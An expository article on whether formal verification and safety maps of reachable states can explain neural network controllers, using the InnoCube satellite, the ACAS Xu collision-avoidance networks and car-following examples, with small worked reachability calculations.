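# Can Formal Verification Explain a Neural Network Controller to Engineers?

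## What engineers want explained, and what verification delivers

A neural network controller is a trained neural network that receives the state of a physical system, or measurements of it, and outputs a control action such as a wheel torque or a thrust direction. Engineers have built such controllers for vehicles, robot arms, power systems and spacecraft. Training sets the network's numerical weights, but nobody writes down the rule those weights implement. Formal verification is a family of methods for proving mathematically that a stated property holds for every input or starting state in a set. It has traditionally been used for certification, but some researchers now also present its results as explanations, especially maps that divide a system's starting states into safe and unsafe regions.

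### A controller with no readable rule

InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite from the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin, went into orbit in January 2025. On 30 October of that year a neural network turned it to a commanded attitude, meaning its orientation in space. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, present this as the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. Once a second the network receives 39 numbers: the attitude error, the rotation rates, the speeds of three reaction wheels, magnetic field readings and the last command, most of them for both the present second and the one before. Three hidden layers of 64 neurons turn these into three wheel torques. (A reaction wheel is a flywheel. Spinning it up one way turns the satellite the other way.)

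The same satellite carries a classical controller whose rule fits on one line. Apart from two correction factors, it reads

torque = −k_p × attitude error − k_d × rotation rate

and an engineer can see at once what it does. The further the satellite points from its target, the harder the wheels push it back, and the faster it turns, the harder they brake. Doubling k_p doubles the push. The network has about 11,000 weights and biases, and none of them has a meaning of that kind. They are no secret: the team uploaded them as a file of about 105 kilobytes, and anyone who has the file can calculate the torque for any input. But there is no shorter route from the numbers to the behaviour than doing the calculation, input by input.

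A single torque matters little. The controller and satellite form a closed loop in which each torque changes the satellite's rotation, the sensors measure the new rotation, and that measurement becomes part of the next input. A fifteen-minute experiment contains about 900 actions, each computed from a state that earlier actions helped produce. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a controller can be robust at every step and still break a safety requirement, because small errors compound.

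So engineers test the loop by running it. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests for another small satellite, on which a network steers a sensor towards its target while keeping it clear of the Sun. Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simulations with textbook physics, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with flight hardware in the loop. The tests caught several faults, including an error in how the attitude commands were calculated. When the team re-ran the ground tests from the flight's actual starting conditions, the results closely matched the data from orbit.

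This is good evidence, but Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, object that random (Monte Carlo) simulation tests a finite number of points and leaves everything between them unexamined. A satellite with three wheels needs at least nine numbers to describe a starting state (three each for attitude, rotation and wheel speed), and testing just ten values of each would take a billion runs. After 3,000 random runs without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand, provided that starting states in real operation are distributed as they were in the simulation. But no number of runs can rule out a small failing region between the samples. Such regions are a particular concern with neural networks, because researchers have repeatedly found adversarial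 examples, which are inputs that differ almost imperceptibly from harmless ones and make the network fail.

### What a verifier computes

Formal verification examines the whole set of inputs instead of a sample from it. It needs a property, a precise statement of what must hold. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) write a property of a network as a precondition and a postcondition. For every input x that satisfies the precondition, the output f(x) must satisfy the postcondition. One such property would be "Whenever the satellite turns faster than 10 degrees per second about an axis, the commanded torque opposes the turn", which concerns one action at a time.

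A closed-loop property concerns trajectories. InnoCube's flight software switches the network off if the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis, because fast rotation strains the flexible antennas. The matching property would be that the rotation stays within that limit for the full fifteen minutes from every starting state in a given set. Djebko and colleagues enforced the limit with a monitor during the flight. A verifier would try to prove beforehand that the monitor would never need to switch the network off.

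To do so, the verifier needs a model of the satellite as well as the network. Let g be that model, so that a state x is followed by the state g(x, f(x)). The verifier begins with the set R₀ of starting states. The set R₁ contains g(x, f(x)) for every x in R₀, R₂ follows from R₁ in the same way, and so on up to the time limit. Together these sets make up the reachable set, which *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) defines as every state the closed loop could enter in some time interval. If the reachable set contains no forbidden state, the property holds for the model.

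Exact calculation can take exponential time, so most verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true reachable set and usually some states that cannot occur. Kwiatkowska and Zhang illustrate the loss of precision with a toy network. It has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and one of its neurons never outputs more than 6. Plain interval arithmetic, which treats the quantities feeding that neuron as if they varied independently, gives an upper bound of 8. A finer method, which encloses each bend in the network's function between straight lines, gives 7. Neither bound proves the true property that the neuron never exceeds 6.5. But if the square of possible inputs is split into four quarters and the straight-line method is applied to each, the largest of the four bounds is exactly 6.5, which proves the property without any change to the network.

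All of these bounds are sound, so a verifier that uses them never reports a false property as proved, however loose the bounds are. Everett explains that looseness does more harm in a closed loop than in a single calculation, because each step's over-approximated output feeds the next step's input and the excess compounds.

The quarters of the square are cells, pieces of a divided state space that the verifier treats one by one. A safety map divides the starting states of a closed loop into cells and labels each with its result:

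- **Proved safe**: a guarantee covers every starting state in the cell.
- **Shown unsafe**: the verifier has found a counterexample, a concrete trajectory from the cell that violates the property.
- **Unproved**: there is neither a guarantee nor a counterexample.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang distinguish the same outcomes for properties in general, and Everett's equivalent is "yes", "no" or "unsure". The unproved label is easy to misread because such a cell may contain a real failure, or the only problem may be the bound, as it was for the toy neuron before the cut. Published maps do not always distinguish unproved cells from unsafe ones. Evans and Armellin colour a cell unsafe when its computed bound exceeds the mission's tolerance, but they don't show a trajectory that fails, so the cell is only unproved.

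Engineers disagree about how widely formal verification can be applied. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, reports growing demand for certified closed-loop properties. Hobbs and colleagues consider formal verification impractical for complex spacecraft control because it works only for small state spaces and short time horizons.

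### Five questions about a controller

Suppose the network turns InnoCube too fast and the monitor shuts the network down. An engineer might ask where else this happens, how bad it can get, why the network chose that torque, what inside the network produced it, or what change would fix it. "Explain the controller" can mean answering any of these questions, and verification answers some of them much better than others.

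**Where does it fail?** This is the question a safety map answers most directly. Marzari and colleagues also describe "enumeration-based" methods, which compute the entire set of inputs for which a controller selects an unsafe action. The answer can be correct but hard to read, because exact methods often return the unsafe set as many small flat-sided fragments. These fragments exhaust the computer's memory and, according to the survey, hinder interpretation.

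An engineer who asks how badly a system fails can mean how far it exceeds its limit or how much of the operating range is affected. To answer the first question, a verifier can give a bound for each cell, such as that no trajectory starting there exceeds 23 degrees per second, though the true worst case may be well below that bound. To answer the second, Marzari and colleagues suggest estimating the size of the unsafe region or the probability that the system enters it.

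**Why did it choose this action?** Reachable sets are little help here, but the verifier that computes them can also be used to find explanations. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input values that fixes the controller's action whatever the other inputs are. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs whose change can alter the action. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) finds abductive explanations that hold when the other inputs vary within a small range. It frees the inputs one after another within that range and uses a verifier to check each time whether the output can change. The paper tests this on image classifiers and on a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) treats the guarantee itself as the explanation. Its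 "even if" explanation of a network's decision is, for example, a proof that the network will not classify a stop sign as a 60 km/h sign when certain pixels change. All of these results concern one output at one input, and none follows the control loop to its next step.

**What inside the network produces the action?** A standard verification result contains almost no information about this. In *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023) took the interval that the verifier computes for each neuron in the last hidden layer, discarded the neurons that the proof didn't need, and examined which parts of the image the remaining ones responded to. For image classifiers with ordinary training, the proofs relied on spurious features. Networks trained to be provable had proofs without spurious features, but those proofs also missed some meaningful ones.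 So a guarantee can be valid but rely on features that an engineer would reject.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) works in the opposite direction, from understanding to proof. It first explains what algorithm a network implements, then uses that explanation to shorten a proof of the network's accuracy. By default, the most compact proofs guarantee nothing useful. Using more of the explanation recovered only part of the lost accuracy bound, because the explanation did not completely match the network's internals. People also had to supply the understanding before it could help with the proof. Neither of these studies examined a controller, so their findings may not carry over unchanged.

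**What change would fix it?** No verifier in this literature identifies the change. A counterexample or an unsafe region can show engineers where to collect more training data or where to install a backup that overrides the network, and Marzari and colleagues list both uses. The first network to fly on the InnoCube satellite could exceed 20 degrees per second on large turns, because its training had imposed no limit on rotation speed. Djebko and colleagues retrained it with a penalty on rates above 10 degrees per second. A safety map might have marked starting attitudes far from the target as unsafe, but it would not have shown that the training lacked a limit.

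### Does a safety map explain?

The claim that verification explains a controller has a fairly clear source in Evans and Armellin, who introduce their method through explainable AI, the field that tries to make the predictions of machine-learning models understandable. They consider two of its tools, heatmaps and kernel methods. Heatmaps colour a network's inputs by their influence on its output. Kernel methods measure how similar two inputs are once the data have been mapped into another space, and use this to study how the network generalises between them. Evans and Armellin grant that both can offer insight into why a controller chose a particular action, but judge them inadequate for controllers because a mission depends on many actions composed over a trajectory and neither tool bounds the possible outcomes. Their own method computes such bounds cell by cell for two simulated spacecraft,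 and in their conclusion they liken the resulting map to a heatmap. The European Space Agency's project page for the same work, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024), similarly opens with black boxes and explainable AI and finishes with a "validated safety certificate".

A safety map looks roughly like a heatmap, but it can't replace one. A heatmap's colours show how much each input counted towards one decision, while a safety map's colours show what can happen from each starting state.

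Wu and colleagues take the opposing view that proving a property, or refuting it with a counterexample, "does not shed light on *why* a network makes a specific prediction". That is correct, but it does not quite answer Evans and Armellin, who say openly that they are not interested in specific predictions. The dispute is over whether an account of outcomes can count as an explanation when it leaves out the reasons for them.

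A guarantee states that a property holds throughout a set, while a description states how outcomes vary across the state space. A cause is whatever produces those outcomes, whether in the weights, the training or the physics of the system. A safety map gives a guarantee for each proved cell, and its hundreds of separate results together form a description. It doesn't contain causes, though it may help someone find one. It can still be useful without them, because engineers routinely work with descriptions. For example, operators use a pump's performance curve to predict the flow at a given pressure, even though the curve doesn't show the shape of the impeller.

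A fair test of an explanation is therefore whether it helps an engineer predict the controller's behaviour in new cases, locate a cause or choose a fix. A result that helps with none of these may still be a valuable certificate, but calling it an explanation adds nothing. By this standard, a proved cell has some claim to be an explanation. An engineer who picks a starting state inside it, even one that nobody has simulated, knows that the modelled outcome will stay within tolerance, though not which path the system will take. An unproved cell supports no such prediction, so it can explain something only if it leads someone to a cause.

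## Choosing the property and the assumptions

A proved cell lets an engineer predict only what the property covers. If the property is that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other, an engineer can't use its proof to predict how often the controller orders a needless turn. The proof also holds only for aircraft that fly as assumed in the model. The choice of property and assumptions therefore determines much of what a result can explain before any verifier runs. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a good example because researchers have checked the same networks against very different properties.

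### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu issues turn advisories to an aircraft (the "ownship") when another aircraft (the "intruder") comes near. Its designers worked out the advisories in advance and stored them in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified avionics hardware. Researchers then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. In the verification literature, "ACAS Xu" usually refers to these networks, which compress an early prototype.

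*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the ownship's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). A network scores each advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

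The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of nine chosen values for the time to loss of vertical separation and the five possible previous advisories. Each network has 300 neurons and takes the remaining five of the system's seven inputs. The system can switch networks after every advisory. For example, after it issues "weak left", the next decision comes from a network trained for an aircraft already turning weakly left. If both aircraft stay at the same altitude, only five of the networks are used.

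### One output or a whole encounter

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses them, as 186 separate problems. All ten are open-loop properties, meaning that they concern one output of one network at one moment. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, added ten closed-loop properties, which follow an encounter from start to finish. Some examples from both sets:

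| Property | Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| φ1, open loop | Intruder at least 55,948 ft away at 60 ft/s or less; ownship at 1,145 ft/s or more | Score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 |
| φ3, open loop | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft straight ahead and approaching; both aircraft at 960 ft/s or more | Clear of conflict does not have the lowest score |
| φ6, open loop | Intruder at least 12,000 ft away, 40 degrees or more off the nose, heading the opposite way | Clear of conflict has the lowest score |
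| Right closing, closed loop | Intruder 43,736 ft away, ahead and to the right, on a collision course | The aircraft never come within 500 ft |
| Head-on, closed loop | Intruder 120,000 ft ahead; both aircraft at 600 ft/s | The aircraft never come within 500 ft |

φ1 is meant to ensure that a distant, much slower intruder causes no alert, but it requires only that the score for clear of conflict be at most 1,500. A score of 1,400 satisfies it even if "strong left" scores 1,300 and is therefore chosen. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues criticise the property on these grounds, arguing that the figure of 1,500 is an artefact of the networks' design and that a better property would specify the chosen advisory. In 2017 the verifier proved φ1 for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) reports proofs for all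 45, but an engineer still cannot conclude from them that such an intruder will cause no alert.

Property φ3 sounds closer to safety, and Katz and colleagues proved it for all 42 networks to which it applies, but it does not guarantee that the aircraft avoid a near-collision. In this situation the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are within 500 feet of each other in under 0.7 seconds. In that time even a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by less than 15 feet, so at equal altitude the near-collision happens even if every network satisfies φ3. The property is still a sensible check, since a network that output "clear of conflict" here would plainly be broken. But whether the aircraft stay apart depends on the advisories of the previous minute, how the aircraft responded to them, and which networks the system switched between, none of which an open-loop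 property covers.

A failed open-loop property does not always mean danger either, because the property itself can be at fault, as φ2 was. In the same situation as φ1, φ2 requires that the clear-of-conflict advisory never has the worst score. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. But a counterexample to φ8 confirmed a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, which the researchers planned to correct by retraining.

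Closed-loop properties can also miss unnecessary manoeuvres. According to Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, who analysed the wider ACAS X family, the system must help pilots avoid collisions while interrupting them as little as possible, and these goals conflict. A controller that swerved away from every distant aircraft might pass every closed-loop test in the table, and only a property like φ6 would reveal the problem.

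### From starting states to threshold

**Starting states.** Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proved all ten of their encounters safe, with the ownship starting anywhere in a box of ±5,000 by ±200 feet and with fixed speeds and headings. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) considered every encounter that begins just outside the system's range of 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), at any heading and any speed in the operating range, and found collisions. The two results are compatible because the ten boxes are a tiny part of this larger set, which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues never meant them to cover.

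Bak and Tran then narrowed the set until a proof succeeded, with the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. At 950 to 1,000, the proof failed again. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, roughly the speed of sound at an airliner's cruising altitude, so the guarantee covers speeds that few unmanned aircraft will ever reach. It also applies only to a modified system, which rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them.

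A starting set can also be too broad. If it includes states from which no controller could escape, such as those in φ3 at equal altitude, the map will show failures there caused by the physics rather than the network.

**Time horizon.** A proof that covers 100 seconds does not rule out a failure after that. One collision that Bak and Tran found took 159 seconds to develop, and a verifier with a two-minute limit could have labelled its starting state as proved safe. Their method has no fixed time limit, because it works backwards from the collision until it reaches a possible starting state or runs out of earlier states.

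**Event.** In the closed-loop studies, the event is a near mid-air collision, a separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A verifier that checks only at intervals can miss a collision between checks. Bak and Tran check once a second, but two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the whole 1,000-foot zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that standard techniques could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

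**Threshold.** Suppose a verifier computes, for each cell of a map, a distance below which the separation can never fall, and a simulator records the closest approach among some trajectories from the same cell. With invented numbers:

| Cell | Guaranteed separation | Closest simulated approach | Label at 500 ft | Label at 1,000 ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,300 ft | 2,600 ft | proved safe | proved safe |
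| B | 800 ft | 1,300 ft | proved safe | unproved |
| C | 700 ft | 900 ft | proved safe | shown unsafe |
| D | 350 ft | 1,150 ft | unproved | unproved |

Doubling the required separation cuts the number of proved cells from three to one. The controller, its trajectories and the verifier's calculations do not change. An engineer who sees only the colours could easily think the second map shows a worse controller. Publishing the computed distances with the map would avoid this, since readers could then apply their own threshold.

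Even a well-chosen threshold can go wrong when it is converted for the verifier, because engineers work in feet and radians while the networks take rescaled numbers. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes a test in which the ACAS Xu properties were stated in physical units and converted automatically. One verifier's results stayed the same, but another reported counterexamples to φ4, φ5 and φ9, which have none under the original specification.

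### Assumptions about sensors, actuators and other aircraft

Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors, a constant ownship speed, turns that begin at once and at exactly the ordered rate, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They call many of these assumptions fairly strong. The assumptions are right for finding faults, because noise or a slow pilot cannot explain a failure under ideal conditions. But they limit what a proof of safety shows, because each one removes a difficulty that a real aircraft would face.

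Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, propose ways to relax the assumptions one at a time, for example by allowing position errors of 100 feet, weak turns of anywhere from 1.3 to 1.7 degrees per second, and delays of up to a quarter of a second. They also measured the effect of the intruder's behaviour. In a million random encounters at equal altitude, 8 ended in a near-collision when the intruder flew straight. When it held a constant turn, between 411 and 599 did, depending on the turn. These are only simulations, but a rise of at least fiftyfold with the same networks shows how much a "safe" label can depend on assuming that the intruder flies straight. If the intruder is faster than the ownship and keeps turning towards it, no controller can guarantee separation, so the property has to include some limit on the intruder's behaviour.

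### Taking the property from a proof

The open-loop properties above came from engineers' judgment of which advisories are reasonable. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, instead derive their properties from a proof. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions a controller may choose from in each state. Engineers first prove, without a network, that any controller that obeys the envelope keeps the system safe indefinitely. VerSAILLE then converts the envelope into a property of a single network output.

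Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, give a deliberately simple example. A car must stay at a positive position p. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and acts again within T seconds. The property is

if p > 0, then p + T·v > 0

With T at half a second and the car at 10 metres, any velocity above −20 metres per second is allowed. Such a velocity keeps the position positive until the next decision, and the same argument applies at every later decision. An open-loop property can therefore establish closed-loop safety, provided that someone has already proved that the property is sufficient.

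Their main case is a car that follows another on a single-lane highway. The envelope is about stopping distances. To hold its speed, the following car needs

gap > L + v²/(2b) + v·T − u²/(2B)

where the gap runs between the same points on the two cars, L is a car's length, v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, b is the braking that the rear car can always achieve, B is the hardest braking of the front car, and T is the longest time between decisions. An engineer can read this rule and see what each assumption costs. If both cars drive at 30 metres per second, T is one second and both brake at 5 metres per second squared, the gap must exceed a car's length by 30 metres. If the rear car can only count on 4, the figure becomes 52.5 metres, and holding speed with 40 metres to spare is no longer permitted.

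A network that passes this check still has no readable rule, but it is proven to stay within one that engineers wrote. The proof explains the limits of the network's behaviour, but not why it accelerates when coasting would also be allowed. A failed check is also useful because it identifies the decision that broke the rule, whereas a collision may come long after the decision that caused it. Breaking the rule doesn't necessarily lead to a crash, though, because the envelope allows for the worst that the other car might do.

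Both networks that Prebet and colleagues trained failed verification. The verifier returned 14,917 regions of rule-breaking inputs for the first and 11,059 for the second. The first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulated runs in which the front car braked hard, even though a crash was avoidable from every starting state. The front car had rarely braked hard in the simulator used to train it. The second network was trained with frequent emergency braking and had no crashes in 1,000 such runs, but simulations started from its rule-breaking regions produced thousands of crashes. The envelope was still useful as a runtime monitor. By overriding forbidden actions, it cut the first network's crashes under hard braking to zero.

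Teuber and colleagues had more success with a system related to ACAS Xu, whose networks issue climb and descent advisories. They used the envelope from Jeannin and colleagues to check eight networks, one for each previous advisory, against intruders in level flight. Two passed and six failed. The check leaves out clear-of-conflict advisories, and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders also found violations for the two networks that had passed.

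A readable envelope also has to describe the system that the network controls. According to the written specification for the highway case, the "brake" action always slows the car. In the simulator supplied with it, "brake" lowered a target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would speed up to 15. Prebet and colleagues found the mismatch by inspecting the supplied networks by hand. The proof did not apply to those networks, so they trained their own with direct control of braking.

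## Computing a map of safe and unproved regions

Once an engineer has fixed the property and the assumptions, a program can compute the map. Most methods follow roughly the same loop:

1. Divide the starting states into cells, usually boxes that give each state variable a range.
2. For each cell, compute a bound on everything the controller could output there.
3. Combine the cell, the bound and the model of the system into a set that contains every possible next state. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from that set until the time limit.
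4. Compare all these sets with the property. If none of them contains a forbidden state, the starting cell is proved safe.
5. Split each remaining cell into smaller ones and return to step 2. Stop when every cell has a proof, the cells reach a minimum size or the time runs out.

Any cell left over is unproved unless a simulation from inside it breaks the property.

If the controller picks from a short list of advisories, as ACAS Xu does, the bound in step 2 is a list of every advisory that the network might issue somewhere in the cell. The program then has to follow each advisory from the whole cell, even if the network issues it only in a corner.

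### An example small enough to check by hand

Take a system with a single state x, which starts anywhere between 0 and 2. Its controller is a network with one neuron,

u = −0.5 ReLU(x)

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The next state is x + u, and the property is that it lies between −0.6 and 1.6.

Start with interval arithmetic on the whole cell. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, so u lies between −1 and 0. Adding the ranges of x and u gives a lowest next state of 0 − 1 = −1 and a highest of 2 + 0 = 2. Both ends are outside the safe band, so the cell is unproved. Splitting the cell at x = 1 and repeating the calculation changes the result:

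| Cell | Range of u | Computed next states | True next states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | −1 to 0 | −1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | unproved |
| 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0 | −0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | proved safe |
| 1 to 2 | −1 to −0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1 | proved safe |

The two halves cover every starting state, so the property holds. It was never close to failing, because x is never negative here and the next state is therefore 0.5x, which stays between 0 and 1. The computed value of −1 is impossible, since it would require x to be 0 in the sum while the controller responded to x = 2. An engineer who saw only the first row might search for a fault that the controller doesn't have.

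A real failure leaves an unproved region however small the cells are. Suppose the top of the safe band were 0.9 instead of 1.6. Every start above 1.8 would then break the property. Smaller cells would shrink the unproved region towards the stretch from 1.8 to 2, and one simulation from x = 2, which lands on 1, would confirm the failure. So if an unproved region shrinks as the cells get smaller, the verifier's imprecision caused at least part of it. If the region settles at a fixed size, it is worth simulating from states inside it.

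The overestimate grows with a second step. The computed range of −0.5 to 1 becomes −1 to 1, and the range of 0 to 1.5 becomes −0.75 to 1.5. The method can no longer prove either half safe, although the true state after two steps is between 0 and 0.5. Starting with four cells instead of two restores the proof.

### Lines and stars instead of intervals

The error in the first row of the table arose because interval arithmetic dropped the link between u and x. The range for u is exact, so a better bound on the controller alone would not have helped. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) classifies closed-loop verifiers by whether they keep this link. Some compute only the range of the controller's outputs and pass it to a separate tool for the physics. These are easy to assemble from existing software, but their errors can build up quickly when the starting set is large or the physics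 is nonlinear. Others carry a formula that ties each reachable state to its starting state, such as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial with an error margin.

**Linear bound propagation** bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines. ReLU(x) equals x if the input cannot be negative, and 0 if it cannot be positive. The bounds are inexact only when the input range crosses zero. For inputs from −1 to 3, for example, the upper line is 0.75x + 0.75, which touches the function at both ends of the range, and the lower line can be any αx with α between 0 and 1.

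The verifier then works backwards from the output, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains. It replaces the last layer's neurons with their lines, rewrites the result in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until it has bounded the output between two linear functions of the network's inputs. For a lower bound, it uses the lower line of every neuron with a positive coefficient and the upper line of every neuron with a negative one. A linear function over a box has its minimum at a corner, and the signs of the coefficients determine which corner. The pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. In the worked example, the neuron's input is never negative, so u is exactly −0.5x, the next state is 0.5x, and the proof succeeds without a split.

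**Star sets** also keep the link between the state and the controller's output. In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) describe a set by a centre, direction vectors and linear limits on the distance along each. The starting states in the example become x = 1 + a, with a between −1 and 1. The controller's output is u = −0.5 − 0.5a, with the same a, so the sum is 0.5 + 0.5a, which again lies between 0 and 1. A layer's weights change only the centre and the directions. Where a neuron's input can have either sign, the method splits the star in two. It leaves the part with positive input unchanged and sets the neuron's output to zero in the other part. The result is exact for a linear system and a ReLU network, but the number of stars can grow with every step.

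### Emergency braking and cruise control

Tran and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that approaches a stationary vehicle. One network sets the brake from the distance and speed, and a second converts the brake command and speed into an acceleration. Older methods based on intervals or polyhedra did not preserve the relationship between the command and the speed, so their reachable sets became too loose to use after two time steps. The new method computed the car's reachable sets with exact star sets for 50 steps, or 3.3 seconds of simulated time, in 831 seconds. A faster version, which replaces all the stars with one box after each step, took 104 seconds and gave almost the same sets.

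They then mapped the safe starting states. The property was, roughly, that the car always has enough time left to stop by braking fully. For each ten-metre band of distance, they raised the highest starting speed until the proof failed:

| Starting distance | Highest speed proved safe |
|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 4 m/s |
| 30–40 m | 8 m/s |
| 50–60 m | 15 m/s |
| 70–80 m | 21 m/s |
| 90–100 m | 26 m/s |

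This safety map is easy to use. An engineer can look up a car 75 metres away at 20 metres per second and know that it keeps its margin for the next 50 steps of the model.

Tran and colleagues call the result the entire safe region, but their search stops when safety becomes uncertain, so speeds above the limit are only unproved. They estimate that full braking stops the car within v²/25 metres. At 10 metres, a car could stop from almost 16 metres per second, yet the proof covers speeds only up to 4 metres per second. The network may brake too gently at that distance, because every training run began about 100 metres from the obstacle and the car came close only after braking for a long time. The check may also be too strict, because it combines the worst distance, speed and acceleration in each reachable set even if they never occur together. The map does not show which explanation is right.

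Their cruise-control experiment is clearer evidence that an unproved cell can mislead. A lead car brakes suddenly, and the network must keep a safe distance for five seconds. Tran and colleagues compared four networks over ten ranges of the lead car's starting position. They proved all ten ranges safe for a network with 100 neurons, but only five for one with 200. Random simulations found no violations by any network in these ranges. When the lead car started much closer, the simulations found violations by all four. Tran and colleagues call the 100-neuron network the safest, but the evidence shows only that it was the easiest to verify.

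### From a toy car to aircraft

In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) divided the whole state space into cells, not just the starting states. They used a verifier to find which actions the network could take in each cell. From the physics, they worked out which cells could come next and marked the reachable cells step by step. The resulting pictures show where the system can go, but not which starting states are safe, because a single result covers the entire starting set.

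Julian and Kochenderfer first tested their method on the "mountain car", a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. They wanted to prove that the car gets out from every starting position and speed. If a cell could be its own successor, the proof had to allow for the car staying there forever, so they split every such cell, ending with 341,523 in total. The smallest cells clustered at low speeds, at the bottom of the valley and on a slope where full power barely overcomes gravity. The grid therefore hints at where the task is delicate, though they split the cells only to make the proof work.

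Testing 100 random points in every cell took 173 seconds and missed one action that the verifier ReluVal found in 73 seconds. The proof still held when random disturbances of up to 0.25 were added to the car's acceleration command, which is −1, 0 or 1. In 10,000 simulations where the disturbance always opposed the car, the car still escaped whenever the disturbance was below 0.5. Between 0.25 and 0.5 there was neither a proof nor a known failure, and the researchers attributed at least part of this gap to the size of the cells.

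A second paper, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), applied the method to two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. VerticalCAS issues climb and descent advisories through nine small networks. The analysis used 653,600 cells and completed 52.5 million ReluVal queries in 5.5 processor-hours. An earlier version of the analysis took 175 processor-hours to complete 32.8 million Reluplex queries.

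The proof assumed an intruder in level flight and, at first, a pilot who responds to every alert with one fixed acceleration. Julian and Kochenderfer then let that acceleration vary:

| Variation allowed, either way | Guaranteed vertical separation | Result (100 ft required) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ft/s² | 390 ft | proved safe |
| 2 ft/s² | 215 ft | proved safe |
| 4 ft/s² | 113 ft | proved safe |
| 5 ft/s² | 101 ft | proved safe |
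| 6 ft/s² | 12 ft | unproved |

These separations apply at the moment the aircraft lose horizontal separation. With fixed accelerations, the reachable set stopped changing 29 seconds later, so the guarantee for that case has no time limit. The paper notes that over-approximation alone could account for the last row.

A failed proof can help engineers find out why it failed. When the pilot could respond up to three seconds late, the reachable set included collisions, and Julian and Kochenderfer worked out how they arose. If the intruder is slightly above the aircraft, the network orders a descent, but the pilot is still following an older order and climbs past the intruder. The network then orders a climb just as the pilot begins to descend, and the cycle repeats. The researchers added a rule that blocks a second reversal, and the proof then succeeded. This is good evidence that repeated reversals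 made the first proof fail, but not that pilots would really fall into the cycle.

HorizontalCAS, which issues turn advisories, was much harder to verify. It took 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 processor-hours. The researchers changed the networks' inputs from distance and bearing to x and y coordinates because the verifier's bounds were too loose with the original inputs. They proved a separation of 1,046 feet for exact turn rates and a slightly slower intruder flying straight, but the proof failed when they allowed slight variation in the turn rates. Retrained networks tolerated 0.2 degrees per second of variation but issued alerts more often. The proof failed again at equal speeds because over-approximation let the modelled intruder get closer than a real one could.

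### A map of ACAS Xu

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) produced a full safety map, with a label for each group of starting states. They analysed the five ACAS Xu networks for aircraft at equal altitude. Every encounter began with the intruder on a circle 8,000 feet from the ownship and lasted up to 20 seconds. The intruder flew straight at 600 feet per second and the ownship flew at 700. Dividing the circle into 629 arcs and the possible headings into 316 slices gave 198,764 cells. If the program could not prove a cell safe, it split the cell into eight, and did so again if necessary. The analysis also covered the time between decisions, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer checked the state once a second.

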